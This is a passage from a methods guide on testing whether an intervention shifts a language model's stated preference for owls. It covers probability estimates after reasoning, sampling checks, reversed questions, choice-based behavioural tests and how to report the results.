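The researcher can estimate each model's probability of "owl" after reasoning by sampling 50 chains of thought from that model and averaging the probability of "owl" after each one. Averaging log-probabilities instead would give too much weight to chains that make "owl" almost impossible. Each model must write its own chains, because using the same text for both would remove any effect of the intervention on the reasoning.

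This method is often no more precise than counting 50 answers, because if a reasoning chain ends by settling on an animal, the probability of "owl" after it will be close to 0 or 1. The usual check that the candidate answers hold most of the probability also applies at the position after the reasoning. Ahnert and colleagues measured probabilities at that position in their reasoning models and got invalid answers from them especially often.

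Kaplan recommends testing a reasoning model with reasoning both on and off. For a preference study, that means reporting both the fold increase with reasoning off and the change in final answers with reasoning on.

### A checking procedure

As a first check, the researcher should sample answers to the same neutral prompts from both the treated model and the sham baseline, using the same answer opening as in the probability reading, a temperature of 1 and no top-p cut-off. The researcher should then compare the number of owl answers with the number the probabilities predict.

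Suppose "owl" has an average probability of 4% over 20 prompts, and the researcher samples 50 answers to each. About 40 of the 1,000 answers should name an owl, with a standard error of about 6, so a count between 28 and 52 is consistent with the measured probability. A count of 5 would suggest that replies beginning with "owl" go on to name another animal, or that the software isn't sampling from the distribution the researcher measured. A count of 120 would suggest that many replies name an owl but begin with a different word, as in "snowy owl". If the measured probability is only 0.01%, 1,000 answers are too few to test it (see the first section).

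A second round, with no answer opening and with the product's normal decoding settings, shows what users will see.

Simple string matching can be unreliable for scoring written answers. When Wang and colleagues compared first tokens with written replies, it identified the chosen option only 55% of the time, while a small model fine-tuned on 80 hand-labelled replies reached 96%. One-word answers are easier to score, but the researcher should still read a sample, which also shows whether the model still writes normal text. A broken model can repeat a word for reasons unrelated to preference, so Feng and colleagues discarded training settings under which fewer than 90% of the student model's answers were prose.

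The next check is the reversed question, which the worked example used to separate a preference for owls from a tendency to write "owl". Few models name owls as their least favourite animal to begin with, so a fall in how often they do would be hard to see. A fall is easier to see when the model chooses between two animals. The researcher can ask "Which do you like less, owls or lions?" in both orders and check whether the treated model picks owls less often than the sham does.

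The last check is to give the model a task in which the preference should matter, and the result can depend on the task chosen. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven chat models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first had each model choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving the lives of different animal species. The rankings they fitted to these choices predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then read that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition, and wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations.

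Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the work done for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with chance. When the models were simply urged to do well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so they could detect an improvement. A real preference may therefore have no effect on the quality of a model's work. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

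A task that involves a choice is therefore a better test than one that measures effort. The researcher could ask the model to recommend a wildlife charity or choose a school mascot. Following the design that Wang and colleagues used in *AI Revealed Preferences*, the researcher could also let the model choose whether to write an article about owls or lions, and count how often it chooses each. The test should include a model whose system prompt says it loves owls as a positive control. If even that model doesn't choose owls more often, the task is not sensitive enough.

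The report should give the probabilities and the behaviour side by side, including any disagreement.

| Adjusted fold increase for "owl" | Written answers | Conclusion to report |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | More owls, about as many as predicted | The shift is visible in answers to these prompts |
| Above 1 | Too few owls expected to test | A shift in probability, with no evidence about behaviour |
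| Above 1 | Far fewer owls than predicted | Disagreement, with the preambles, refusals or decoding settings that explain it |
| About 1 | More owls in stories or after reasoning | A change in behaviour that the neutral prompts missed |

A study with many students can also plot each student's log fold increase against the change in its answers. This shows whether larger shifts in probability go with larger changes in behaviour, which a single pair of models can't show.
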